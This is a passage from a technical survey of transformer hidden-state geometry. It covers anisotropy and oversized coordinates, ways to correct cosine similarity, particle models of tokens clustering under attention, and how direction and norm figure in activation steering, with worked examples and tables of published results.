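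These cosines are for the average hidden state of each vocabulary token. Individual occurrences of a token also vary with context, which adds to $s$ and lowers the cosine. If variation within tokens were as large as variation between them, the cosine at GPT-2's layer 6 would fall from 0.60 to 0.43. Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.49 for single tokens at that layer.

An offset compresses differences between cosines but need not change their order. If $c$ is the average cosine and two states' deviations from the offset have a cosine of $q$, the full states have a cosine of about $c + (1-c)q$. With $c = 0.92$, values of $q$ from −1 to 1 produce full cosines from 0.84 to 1. Pairs with the highest $q$ still have the highest full cosines as long as all deviations are about equally long.

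### A few oversized coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel asked which coordinates produce the high cosines. The cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

so the average of each term over random pairs shows how much that coordinate contributes to anisotropy. At GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate contributed 76 percent of the average cosine, and three together contributed 97 percent. At layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6 percent. In two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate contributed much more than 10 percent.

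Coordinates with values far larger than the rest are called *rogue dimensions*. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Such a coordinate is a shared offset along a single axis. Tokens with massive activations often have extreme values in these coordinates too. In many layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two tokens at the start of a text had a cosine above 0.99.

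Most of the anisotropy comes from a few coordinates. With the five largest contributors removed, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is not a property of the whole space. That is a little too strong, because 0.25 is still about seven standard deviations above the average for random directions in 768 dimensions.

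An oversized coordinate that is nearly constant across tokens compresses their cosines but largely preserves the order of similarities, whereas one that varies strongly can determine which tokens look alike. Timkey and van Schijndel measured this effect by correlating the cosines of token pairs before and after removing the coordinates that contributed most to them. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained only 3 percent of the variation in the old ones at XLNet's last layer and 5 percent at BERT's layer 11. At GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82 percent with one coordinate removed but only 23 percent with three removed.

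Euclidean distance has the same weakness. In layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the original distances.

The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity do not dominate the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in the output probabilities. Removing the dominant coordinates had very little effect at the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, while BERT showed a smaller mismatch between their influence on similarity and on predictions. They zeroed each coordinate through the gain and bias of the normalization layer, so it still affected the length by which that layer divides the other coordinates. The experiment therefore shows that the dominant coordinates have little direct effect on predictions at the last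 layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, but it does not rule out an indirect effect through normalization.

### Where does anisotropy come from?

One explanation is that the unembedding rows of rare tokens drift together during training. At each position, training lowers the logits of all tokens that did not come next by moving their unembedding rows away from the hidden state. A rare token almost never comes next, so nearly all training steps push its row away. If the hidden states share an offset, these pushes move the rows of rare tokens in a common direction.

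Gao and colleagues described this "representation degeneration" in 2019. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites their work and later work on rare tokens. It also cites the use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which can let the drift reach the model's input. But this explanation concerns the token vectors, and it is less clear how it would account for a growing offset in the middle layers.

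Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that anisotropy may be inherent to self-attention and not only a result of the training objective. Attention averages over positions, so it can make the tokens in a text more alike.

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested this idea by comparing transformers with Mamba models. Mamba is a *state-space model*, which carries information forward in a memory of fixed size instead of attending to earlier tokens. They collected about 500,000 hidden states from each model. In Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, both transformers, a single principal component accounted for a much larger share of the variance than in Mamba models of the same size. In Jamba2, which has both attention and Mamba layers, this share rose after each attention layer and fell over the following Mamba layers.

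The pattern in Jamba2 is good evidence that attention layers contribute to anisotropy, because it appears within one model. But attention can't be the only cause, because Ethayarajh found that the upper layers of ELMo, which has no attention, were also anisotropic.

Machina and Mercer reported in 2024 that Pythia models have lower anisotropy than earlier work would suggest, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz count Pythia-1.4B as highly anisotropic. Both can be right, because an average cosine and a share of variance measure different things. Suppose 99 percent of hidden states have norm 100 and point in random directions, while 1 percent have norm 7,000 and all point the same way. The average cosine is then almost zero, but one direction contains about 98 percent of the variance.

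Attention sinks could produce this pattern. They might also explain part of the difference between transformers and Mamba, which has no attention weights to place on a sink. Repeating the comparison without the first token of each text would test this.

Bernas and colleagues studied how anisotropy develops during training by measuring the distance between each token's embedding at different checkpoints and its average position across them. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, more frequent tokens stayed closer to their average, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model that learns to fill in missing words, the correlation was about −0.2 at one size and 0.1 at another.

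They argue that this concentration hides the curved parts of the space and leaves a few nearly flat directions, which training then amplifies. In support, they find that gradients concentrate in a few directions extracted from the model's activations. This links anisotropy to how models learn, but the correlation with token frequency alone does not show that frequent tokens cause anisotropy, especially since the correlation nearly vanishes in EuroBERT.

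### Is anisotropy harmful?

Early work treated anisotropy as a defect. Ethayarajh suggested that penalizing it during training might improve models, since making fixed word vectors more isotropic had improved their performance. Bernas and colleagues cite reasons to doubt this. Hidden states that form clusters, for example by topic or word class, can't also be spread evenly over all directions. Some regularization experiments favored keeping or increasing anisotropy. Concentration in a few directions may also help a very large model generalize.

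Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this more directly by training *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact such as a person's occupation from a hidden state. When they limited the probes to the same number of dimensions, accuracy was similar for transformers and Mamba models. Removing the largest principal components also reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both.

Another experiment compressed a token's hidden state, reconstructed it and put it back into the model. At the same level of compression, predictions changed by similar amounts in transformers and Mamba, except at Mamba's last layer, which was more sensitive. A token's nearest neighbors by cosine similarity also overlapped strongly between the two. So the dominant direction in transformers does not seem to crowd out other information, although it can mislead a researcher who compares cosines.

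### Correcting for anisotropy

Several methods make cosines more informative. *Mean-centering* subtracts the average hidden state from every state. *Standardizing* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. A *rank-based measure* replaces each value in a vector with its rank within that vector, then correlates the ranks of the two vectors.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model represents four words by the following vectors, in which the last four coordinates reflect meaning and the first is an oversized coordinate unrelated to it:

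- cat: (150, 2, 1, −2, −1)
- dog: (50, 1, 2, −2, −1)
- car: (150, −2, −1, 2, 1)
- bus: (50, −1, −2, 2, 1)

| Pair | Raw cosine | Mean-centered | Standardized | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.9990 | −0.99 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| cat and car | 0.9991 | 0.99 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| cat and bus | 0.9966 | −1.00 | −0.92 | 0.10 |

The raw cosines are all close to 1, and "cat" is slightly closer to "car" than to "dog". Centering spreads the cosines out but makes this mistake worse, because the first coordinate still varies by 50 in either direction and outweighs the other coordinates. If the first coordinate had been 100 for all four words, centering would have removed it and given cosines of 0.90, −1.00 and −0.90. After either standardizing or ranking, "dog" is the closest match to "cat".

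The oversized coordinate still has the top rank in every vector after ranking, which makes all pairs look somewhat more alike. Without that coordinate, the rank correlation of "cat" and "car" would be −1 instead of 0. With hundreds of coordinates, sharing the top-ranked one would matter far less.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections against human judgments of word similarity. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the similarities of 4,577 word pairs with people's ratings. Standardizing worked best and improved agreement in almost every layer, except for the early layers of BERT. Ranking improved agreement in all layers, but often by a smaller amount. Mean-centering helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the oversized coordinates vary most, as in the example.

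The corrections also showed that the last layers keep information about word meaning. Agreement between raw cosines and human ratings drops sharply in these layers, which had suggested that the information was lost. After standardizing, which kept a few coordinates from dominating the cosine, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones.

Standardizing does not always help. Adler and colleagues measured the share of variance in hidden states that depends on which vocabulary token they represent. Standardizing raised this share from 40 to 90 percent at the input to GPT-2's first layer but lowered it from 52 to 32 percent at layer 4 of Gemma-2. In that Gemma-2 layer, the coordinates with the most variance help distinguish tokens, so giving all coordinates equal weight suppresses useful information.

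### When cosine loses to ranks

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) gives a broader comparison, covering 19 similarity measures, 19 models that turn a sentence into a single vector, and seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. Some of the models are ordinary language models, whose sentence vector is either the average of the token vectors or the vector of the last token. Others were specially trained to give similar sentences a high cosine.

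For each model, Parupudi calculated the share of total variance in its most variable coordinate. If all 768 coordinates varied equally, that share would be 0.13 percent. Ten models had a share below 1 percent and counted as well spread, and the other nine counted as crowded. The table shows the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the human labels, and how much the best alternative to cosine improved it.

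| Models | Agreement with cosine | Average gain from the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ten well-spread models | 0.602 | 0.001 |
| Nine crowded models | 0.324 | 0.055 |

The rank-based measure alone gained 0.053 on the crowded models, so the improvement does not depend on picking the best of 18 alternatives afterward. Measures that add up absolute differences between coordinates also did well, because they don't square large differences. Euclidean distance was slightly worse than cosine. The gains were almost unchanged after scaling all vectors to length 1, so they did not come from the norms.

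Across the 19 models, the share of variance in one coordinate had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain. The correlation was still 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41 percent of its variance in one coordinate. The average cosine of random pairs predicted the gain less well, with a correlation of 0.69. This fits with how an offset compresses cosines, while a highly variable coordinate can change their order.

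Parupudi then removed the ten largest principal components from the vectors. In the crowded models, agreement with cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the best alternative shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10 percent. In the well-spread models, removing the largest components lowered agreement by 0.014, so those components contained useful information there. The experiment is strong evidence that the dominant directions interfere with cosine similarity, although removing them also removes anything else they represent.

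Whether alternatives to cosine work better depends on how crowded a model is, not on whether it has had special training. They help E5-Mistral, which is still crowded despite such training. Cosine works as well as any other measure for multilingual BERT, which is well spread without it. Even after correction, the crowded models remain far below the 0.602 of the well-spread ones, so dominant directions explain only part of the gap.

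These results concern vectors for whole sentences. In GPT-2, pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996, perhaps partly because each sentence vector is an average over tokens that includes the first token, which has an enormous norm. The advantage of ranks could be smaller for single hidden states or for averages that leave out the first token.

### What centering discards

Mean-centering removes the component that all hidden states share, but the model may use that component. Ignoring normalization, a shared offset $M$ in the final hidden state adds $w_t \cdot M$ to the logit of each token $t$, so it can favor common words in every context. Centered states show how tokens differ from one another but omit this constant contribution to the prediction.

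Centering also changes the point from which we measure angles. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) are about 1 degree apart measured from the origin, but 180 degrees apart measured from their mean, (100, 0). The model's normalization layers rescale vectors relative to the origin, so their outputs for these two states are nearly identical. A large angle between centered states may therefore reflect a difference that has little effect on the next layer, unless that layer amplifies it.

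The mean also depends on the texts. If a researcher computes it from medical articles alone, centering removes much of what distinguishes medical language from other language. The same two tokens can then have a different cosine than they would after centering on a broad collection of texts.

Centering can create anisotropy when there are a few extreme tokens. In the earlier collection, 1 percent of hidden states have norm 7,000 and point the same way, while the rest have norm 100 and random directions. The mean has a length of about 70 and points toward the extreme tokens. Subtracting it shifts every ordinary state by about 70 in the opposite direction, which raises their average cosine from 0 to about 0.33. It is safer to leave out such tokens before calculating the mean.

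Even a well-chosen mean leaves other shared components in place. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\text{pos}_t$ is what all tokens at position $t$ share beyond $\mu$, $\text{ctx}_c$ is what all tokens in text $c$ share, and the last term is the remainder. Mean-centering removes only $\mu$.

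The position part is large in GPT-2. Song and Zhong compared its size with that of the centered hidden states, each measured along its strongest direction, and found an average ratio of 0.84 across layers. On the same web text, the ratio was 0.78 in BERT, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2. The context part reflects the topic. In GPT-2, the average cosine between context vectors was 0.44 for texts in the same cluster and 0.10 for texts in different clusters.

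A high cosine between two centered GPT-2 states may therefore mean only that the tokens appear at similar positions in their texts. Subtracting a separate average for each position would remove this similarity, along with any positional information the model uses.

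## Tokens as interacting points on a sphere

In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) use an idealized transformer with little besides attention to study how far attention alone can draw tokens together. They treat tokens as particles on a sphere that attract one another, and prove that under several sets of assumptions all the particles converge to the same point.

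### The equation of motion

If we treat the layer number as continuous time $t$, each layer's update becomes a velocity. Let $x_i$ be the position of token $i$ on the unit sphere and $\dot{x}_i$ its velocity. With $n$ tokens, the simplest version of the particle model is

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_k}}, \qquad P_x\,y = y-(x\cdot y)\,x .$$

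The $a_{ij}$ are softmax attention weights, so the sum is a weighted average of all tokens, including token $i$ itself. The projection $P$ removes the part of this average that points along $x_i$. The rest is tangent to the sphere, so the token moves along the surface and keeps its length of 1.

The general version has three learned matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The weights depend on the dot product of $Qx_i$ and $Kx_j$, and attention averages the vectors $Vx_j$. For most of their results, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues set all three to the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged.

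The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ controls how selective attention is. At $\beta = 0$, every token gets the same weight. As $\beta$ grows, each token gives more weight to the tokens closest to it, and most of all to itself. The projection removes a token's own contribution, so a very large $\beta$ almost stops the motion.

Suppose two tokens on a circle start 60 degrees apart, at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), with $\beta = 1$. The first token's attention weights are 0.62 on itself and 0.38 on the other, so the average is (0.81, 0.33). The projection leaves (0, 0.33). After a time step of 0.1 the token is at (1, 0.033), and rescaling it to length 1 puts it 1.9 degrees from where it started. The other token moves just as far in the opposite direction, so the gap shrinks from 60 to 56.3 degrees.

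If the gap is $\delta$, each token moves toward the other at a speed of

$$\frac{\sin\delta}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\delta)}} .$$

The table converts this to degrees per unit of time.

| Gap | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 60° | 24.8 | 18.7 | 0.55 |
| 120° | 24.8 | 9.1 | 0.00007 |

Changing $\beta$ hardly affects tokens that are already close, but a large $\beta$ almost freezes tokens that are far apart.

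### An energy that never falls

With $Q = K = V = I$, the particles climb an energy,

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i Z_i\,\|\dot{x}_i\|^2 ,$$

where $Z_i$ is the denominator of token $i$'s attention weights. No term in the second sum can be negative, so the energy rises as long as any token moves. It is highest when all tokens are at one point. If $V = -I$, tokens repel one another and the energy falls instead.

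Rising energy doesn't guarantee that the tokens reach its maximum. Two tokens at opposite points of a circle never move, although the slightest displacement would bring them together. The theorems therefore hold for *almost all* starting positions, which excludes balanced arrangements like this one.

### When do all tokens merge?

These are the main clustering results for attention without a causal mask, so that every token can attend to every other:

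| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| $Q=K=V=I$, at least three dimensions, any $\beta$ | One point from almost all starting positions |
| $Q=K=V=I$, two dimensions, $\beta \le 1$ or $\beta \ge n^2/\pi^2$ | One point from almost all starting positions |
| $V=I$, any $Q$ and $K$, all tokens start in one open hemisphere | One point, exponentially fast |
| $V=I$, any $Q$ and $K$, random start, no more tokens than dimensions | One point, exponentially fast |

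The result for three or more dimensions comes from earlier work on synchronization. On a circle with $\beta = 0$, the equation is a special case of the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators synchronize.

The proof for a hemisphere is short. Let $w$ be the hemisphere's central direction, and call $w\cdot x_i$ the height of token $i$. All heights are positive at the start. For the lowest token,

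$$\frac{d}{dt}(w\cdot x_i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\big(w\cdot x_j-(x_i\cdot x_j)(w\cdot x_i)\big) \;\ge\; (w\cdot x_i)\sum_j a_{ij}(1-x_i\cdot x_j) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The first inequality holds because no other token is lower. So the minimum height never falls, and since it cannot exceed 1, its rate of increase must approach zero. That requires the last sum to approach zero, which happens only if all tokens approach the same point. The argument assumes only that the attention weights are positive, so it works for any $Q$ and $K$.

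If there are no more random tokens than dimensions, the tokens always lie in the same hemisphere. With twice as many tokens as dimensions, for example 8,192 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the probability is one half. Real hidden states often share a large offset, which makes a common hemisphere more likely.

If all tokens start out perpendicular to one another, every pair keeps the same cosine $\gamma$ throughout. For $\beta = 0$ it follows

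$$\dot\gamma = \frac{2(1-\gamma)\big((n-1)\gamma+1\big)}{n} .$$

With a thousand tokens, the cosine reaches 0.5 after about 3.5 units of time and 0.99 after 5.8. If one layer counts as one unit, six layers would make all tokens nearly identical. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues prove that random tokens stay close to the corresponding curve when the number of dimensions is large enough, but the rate of convergence they guarantee becomes exponentially slow as $\beta$ grows.

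### Clusters that persist before they merge

A transformer in which all tokens became identical could not predict text. Simulations suggest that the particle model might avoid this for a long time when $\beta$ is large, because tokens first gather into several clusters, which then stay almost still until they merge. Physicists call such a long-lived but temporary state *metastable*.

The two-token formula explains the two time scales. With $\beta = 9$, a gap of 10 degrees shrinks to 1 degree in about 2.3 units of time, while two tokens 120 degrees apart need almost 50,000 units to meet. Nearby tokens would therefore merge within a few layers, but distant clusters would remain separate in a transformer of any practical depth.

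Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues left metastability as an open problem. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that particles can remain near a configuration of several clusters for an exponentially long time. They also illustrated that, after this period, the energy rises in sudden steps separated by flat stretches when time is suitably rescaled.

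This doesn't yet explain how a random starting arrangement reaches such a state. According to Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, other researchers had proved that nearly evenly spread tokens form loose clusters, but these are not tight enough for the persistence theorem to apply.

### Causal masking gives the first token control

In language models that generate text, a causal mask hides later tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. With $V = I$, the projection removes its whole update, so it never moves. Each later token drifts toward the tokens before it.

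Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet prove that for any $Q$, $K$ and $\beta$, all tokens converge to the first token's starting position from almost any start. The energy argument no longer works because the first token attracts the second but not the other way around, so the proof follows the tokens one by one.

Clusters also persisted in a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with $\beta = 64$. Seven had formed by time 150, and they hardly moved until at least time 500.

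The outcome depends mostly on $V$. A single token with a general $V$ usually drifts toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, or toward the opposite point. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet therefore conjecture that if all eigenvalues of $V$ are positive and distinct, the tokens end up in two clusters at these two points. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove part of this conjecture and extend it to weights that change over time.

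If the largest eigenvalue of $V$ is negative, tokens repel one another and spread into clouds in the simulations. Some attention heads of the trained model ALBERT have such a $V$, so a theory in which attention only attracts cannot describe them.

### Normalization sets the speed

The particle model keeps every token on the sphere, as a post-norm transformer without learned gains would. In a pre-norm model the norms are free, but we can still follow the directions. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, show that the placement of normalization changes the equation only by a divisor $s_i$:

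$$\dot{x}_i = \frac{1}{s_i}\,P_{x_i}(A_i), \qquad A_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's direction, and $r_i$ in the table is the token's norm. The last column shows how the difference between tokens, measured as one minus their cosine, shrinks at late times if they start out perpendicular.

| Normalization | Divisor $s_i$ | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $1$ | $e^{-2t}$ |
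| Pre-norm | $r_i$ | $1/t^2$ |
| Sublayer input and output (Peri-LN) | $r_i\,\Vert A_i\Vert$ | $1/t^2$ |
| nGPT with constant step size $\alpha$ | $\Vert A_i\Vert/\alpha$ | $e^{-2\alpha t}$ |

Between times 10 and 20, the difference shrinks by a factor of 4 under pre-norm and by a factor of almost 500 million under post-norm. As tokens align in a pre-norm model, their updates point the same way, so the tokens' norms grow in proportion to time and each update changes their direction less.

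Peri-LN and nGPT also turn the tokens much further in the first layers, because they normalize the output of attention. The average of a thousand perpendicular unit vectors has a length of only about 0.03, so attention with nearly equal weights starts out with tiny updates, and normalizing makes them longer. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues conclude that Peri-LN makes good use of both early and late layers, though they trained no models to test this. Peri-LN does perform better than pre-norm in the training experiments described earlier, but that could be due to its more stable gradients.

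Pre-norm's slower clustering also depends on updates staying about the same size. The slowdown disappears in trained models whose updates grow in proportion to the norm. The formula for $s_i$ is useful for comparing tokens within a layer, but the rates in the table should not be applied to trained models.

*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* also extends the theorem on merging. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), an overview of this research, summarizes the result as a collapse to one cluster whatever the speed factors. For pre-norm and Peri-LN, however, the growth of some token's norm might stall, and the theorem rules this out only when $n < e^\beta$, which for a thousand tokens means a $\beta$ above 6.9.

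### What the particle model leaves out

The theory omits the MLPs, which could push tokens apart. It has one attention head, whereas real layers have many, and most of its theorems use the same simple matrices at all times. Trained transformers have different weights in every layer, so one layer may break up a cluster that the previous layer tightened.

The theorems about merging also describe the limit of infinitely many layers, while most of the models discussed here have between 12 and 80. So metastable clusters are the more relevant prediction for a transformer of ordinary depth.

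Placing tokens on an exact sphere is a further simplification. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues defend it by citing ALBERT XLarge, whose learned gains average 0.44 with a standard deviation of only 0.008, so they barely distort the sphere. Other models have much less uniform gains, and in pre-norm models the norms also vary.

### Do trained transformers form these clusters?

ALBERT is a good first test because it applies the same block of weights at every layer, as the particle model does. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues ran one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge and plotted the cosines of all token pairs. More and more pairs approached a cosine of 1 through all 24 layers, and the trend continued when they ran the block 48 times. This agrees with the theory, but they tested only one text, and a growing offset shared by all tokens would also raise the cosines.

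*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a much broader test. It covers four GPT-2, two ALBERT and two BERT models, with eight texts including prose, code and mathematical notation. A sequence of repeated periods serves as a control. Most importantly, it also tests GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base with random weights.

One measure is the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9:

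| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| ALBERT Base, at its normal 12 layers | about 0% |
| ALBERT Base, run well beyond 12 layers | about 100% |
| ALBERT Base with random weights | 100% by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT XLarge, up to 48 layers | below about 30% |
| GPT-2 Small | up to 87–97% |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | about 1–16% |
| GPT-2 Large with random weights | about 75% |

Transformers with random weights make tokens alike very quickly, as the theory would suggest for nearly uniform attention. Training slows this down in both models that were compared with a random-weight version. Tokens in trained ALBERT Base do eventually collapse together, but only when the model runs for about twice as many layers as it was built for.

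GPT-2 Small is harder to interpret because the shared offset in its last layer alone produces cosines near 0.9 between unrelated tokens. The post measures cosines without subtracting the mean, so its measurements cannot distinguish an offset from clustering.

The study uses HDBSCAN to find separate groups of tokens, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and can leave tokens ungrouped. HDBSCAN finds clusters in every model, but the settings allow a cluster of just two tokens, so even scattered points could produce many clusters. A fair baseline would be to run it with the same settings on random points whose mean and variance in each direction match those of the tokens.

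The evidence for persistence is also limited. The study tracked about 287 clusters over 48 layers of trained ALBERT Base for one text, and found roughly 57 mergers. Some clusters were long-lived, lasting up to about 27 layers, but the average was about 5. The study also finds that the pattern of similarities between tokens often barely changes from one layer to the next. We would expect this in any residual network with small updates, whether or not its tokens form clusters.

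The energy results are clearer. In every trained model, for every text and every $\beta$ tested, the energy fell at one or more layers, although it rose overall. In ALBERT Base with random weights, it rose at every layer for small $\beta$. Peer-reviewed measurements by Timkey and van Schijndel also suggest that the energy can fall in a trained model. For small $\beta$, the energy follows the average cosine, which they found fell between layers 4 and 8 of GPT-2. This evidence is indirect because they compared tokens from different texts, which do not attend to each other.

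The post attributes the falling energy to repulsion by the value matrices. This is plausible given ALBERT's negative eigenvalues, but MLPs could have the same effect. Measuring the energy before and after each sublayer would help distinguish these explanations. The result does not refute the theorem, which assumes $Q = K = V = I$ or a similar symmetry and no MLPs.

The post also reports that ALBERT XLarge collapses more slowly than the narrower ALBERT Base, which it takes to falsify the theorem for three or more dimensions. This conclusion is mistaken because the theorem doesn't cover the speed of collapse.

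The post also withdraws a claim that attention in GPT-2 splits tokens into separate groups. The version with random weights gave the same result, because the causal mask had produced the pattern. This care makes the experiments more credible, but they are forum work that has not been peer reviewed, and the findings on persistence need better baselines.

### Which predictions survive?

The best-supported prediction is that attention tends to make tokens more alike. This happens in the untrained models, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's comparison of attention and Mamba layers within Jamba2 also suggests it.

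In trained models, the energy does not rise steadily, and tokens do not collapse to a single point at normal depth. Metastable clusters remain a reasonable hypothesis. To confirm it, researchers would need to find groups of tokens that remain after the shared offset is subtracted, last longer than the gradual change of the residual stream would predict, and merge in sudden steps.

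## Whether direction or norm carries the information

Several methods for controlling language models assume that a hidden state's direction carries its meaning and that its norm hardly matters. This assumption combines three claims: we can read a concept, such as whether a movie review is positive, from the direction alone; changing the direction changes the model's output; and the norm is irrelevant. The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, because the norm could be useless for telling positive reviews from negative ones and still affect how well the model writes.

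### Reading a concept from direction or norm

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the first claim in seven Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; SST-2 and IMDB, which contain positive and negative movie reviews; and CivilComments, which contains online comments labeled for toxicity. For each model and dataset, they trained separate linear probes on the full hidden states, their directions and their norms.

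The table shows probe accuracy for four of the models. The second column gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, measured at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers.

| Model | Spread of norms | TruthfulQA: full state / direction / norm | SST-2: full state / direction / norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 81.6 / 81.1 / 53.8% | 92.5 / 92.4 / 53.4% |
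| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 70.1 / 70.1 / 57.9% | 91.5 / 91.4 / 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7% | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5% | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2% |

In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the direction probe came within 0.9 percentage points of the full-state probe. The norm probe scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to chance.

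This is good evidence that these concepts can be read from direction, but it is weaker evidence about the norm. In the Llama and Qwen models, the norm varies so little at this token that dividing by it barely changes the data. Gemma is a harder test because its norms vary much more. Removing them made little difference there either, but Gemma's probes were not very accurate to begin with. Comparing the norm with the direction is also uneven, because the direction retains nearly everything except the norm, and few single numbers would do well on their own.

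*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) reports that at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average norms for true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions differed by less than 1 percent. Aparin and Gaintseva measured a spread in norms of about 6 percent for the same model and dataset. If true and false answers both have that spread, a threshold on the norm could correctly distinguish true answers from false ones only about 53 percent of the time, which fits the norm probe's 53.8 percent.

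*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the best directions for reading a concept differ from the best directions for changing the output, even when the experimenters rotate the hidden state instead of adding a vector to it. A claim that a direction is good for changing the output therefore needs its own evidence.

### Three ways to steer

*Steering* means changing hidden states while a model generates text, in order to change that text. Let $u$ be a unit vector for the concept, $r$ the norm of the hidden state $h$, and $w$ the unit vector along the part of $h$ that is perpendicular to $u$. If $\gamma$ is the cosine with $u$ that we want to reach, the three main methods are

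$$\text{addition: } h' = h + \alpha u,$$

$$\text{rotation at fixed norm: } h' = r\left(\gamma u + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,w\right),$$

$$\text{rotation with a norm factor: } h' = \beta r\left(\gamma u + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,w\right).$$

Addition usually applies the same strength $\alpha$ to every token, so the resulting cosine varies. To reach the same $\gamma$ for every token, we can choose $\alpha$ separately for each one. If $c$ is the token's original cosine with $u$, the required strength is

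$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right).$$

The table gives an example with $\gamma = 0.6$ and a hidden state of norm 10 that is perpendicular to $u$. The coordinates are the components along $u$ and $w$.

| Method | Result | Norm | Cosine with $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 |
| Addition, $\alpha$ = 7.5 | (7.5, 10) | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| Rotation at fixed norm | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.6 |
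| Rotation, $\beta$ = 1.2 | (7.2, 9.6) | 12 | 0.6 |

All three methods turn the state by 36.9 degrees, and the steered states differ only in length. Rotation at fixed norm shortens the part along $w$ from 10 to 8, while addition leaves it at 10. If we added the same 7.5 to a state of norm 20 perpendicular to the steering direction, its cosine with that direction would reach only 0.35.

### Changing the norm after a rotation

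Aparin and Gaintseva used these formulas to separate the effects of angle and norm. They calculated $u$ as the difference between the average hidden states for 256 positive and 256 negative examples of a concept. They then steered every token position at the layer three quarters of the way through the model, and measured the damage by perplexity (prediction error) on 200 Wikipedia passages.

The perplexities below are multiples of the value without steering, for $\beta$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 1.2. The task change is the improvement on the four datasets in percentage points, for example in the share of positive reviews the model writes.

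| Target cosine $\gamma$ | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, norm +20% | Task change, original norm | Task change, norm +20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

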